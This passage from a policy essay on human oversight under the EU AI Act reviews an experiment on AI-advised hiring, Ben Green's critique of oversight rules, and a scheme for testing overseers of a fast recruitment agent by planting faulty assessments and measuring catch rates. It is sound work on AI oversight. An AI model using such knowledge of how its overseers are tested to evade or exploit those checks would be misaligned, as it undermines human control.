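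The study's task, choosing between two rows of graded attributes, is much simpler than hiring someone, and some interviewees objected to the choice of attributes and the format of the advice. No participant received the training that Article 26 requires or learned how their choices had turned out. Participants also had to make every choice themselves, whereas someone who supervises an agent may only observe the agent's choices. The results are good evidence that a warning and an override button are not enough, but weak evidence about what trained staff with a fairness target would do.

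### Green's objection and the burden of proof

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people often cannot. A rule that relies on an ineffective overseer then makes a flawed system look acceptable. A government agency can justify adopting a tool it would otherwise have to reject by saying that a person will check it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

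Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises this as a move from human to institutional oversight. Walter (2023) similarly proposed, while the AI Act was still a draft, that regulators rely on human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the specific situation.

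The experiment supports Green's first claim as it applies to discrimination. The claim about blame is harder to apply to the final Act, because its duties fall on the provider and the deployer, not on the employee who oversees the system. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the court also refused to let one firm avoid responsibility on the ground that another had made the formal decision. Neither the Act nor the ruling prevents an employer from blaming its own overseer internally, and a regulator may still be too easily satisfied by a name on an organisation chart.

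Oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts in the United Kingdom who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, though it also lists failures in policing, medicine and sentencing. Anyone who demands proof should also compare the system with what it replaces. The professionals who had no AI advice discriminated too, so rejecting every system whose overseer is imperfect could leave applicants with something worse.

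Defenders of the Act can reply that it already demands more than a person's presence. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, points to the five capabilities listed in Article 14 and to the deployer's duty to provide competence, training, authority and support. On this reading, a deployer that lets an untrained clerk approve everything is breaking the law, and Green's criticism applies to bad compliance rather than to the Act. That reading is fair, but the Act says that the overseer must be "enabled" to do these things and doesn't set a share of errors that she has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that defining effective oversight remains a challenge. Until it is defined, a firm can meet the requirement by providing training certificates and a working stop button.

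### Testing an overseer of a fast agent

Some of Article 14 is easy to test. An engineer can press the stop button during a run, count the actions that still go through, and check whether systems at other firms also stop. It is harder to test whether the overseer would know when to press the button.

Suppose the recruitment agent takes 300 actions an hour. An overseer who looked at each one would have 12 seconds per action. But Article 14 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so she doesn't need to approve every page the agent opens. If the agent needs five actions per applicant, it produces 60 assessments an hour, and she has a minute to review each assessment. She might then miss an error in the five actions behind it, such as a certificate the agent never opened.

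The employer could test her by planting faulty assessments among the real ones, for example some that overlook a required qualification, and correcting them before they affect anyone. It would have to record both the share of faulty assessments she stops and the share of sound ones she stops. An overseer who stops 70% of the faulty assessments and 10% of the sound ones can often tell them apart. One who stops 45% of both does no better than chance, although she would look vigilant in a report that listed only her overrides. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment came close to this second pattern.

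A convincing test also takes time. An overseer would have to catch 29 planted faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of them, because someone with a true rate of 90% would do that less than 5% of the time. If one assessment in 100 is a planted fault and she reviews 300 per shift, the test takes ten shifts. If real faults occur once in 1,000 assessments, planting them more often makes the test easier than the job, since people miss more when targets are rare. At the realistic rate, the test would take 97 shifts. Ten overseers tested together could finish in about ten shifts, but the result would describe the group, and one person who approves everything could go unnoticed.

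Each firm can run only part of such a test. The provider can test its interface before the sale but doesn't know how many cases the deployer will give each person. The deployer knows the workload but can't redesign the interface if its staff fail the test. The coming guidelines or the draft standard could require both firms to publish their results and could set a minimum catch rate for each kind of use. If an overseer then passed at 20 assessments an hour but failed at the agent's rate of 60, the deployer would have to slow the agent down or pay for two more overseers.
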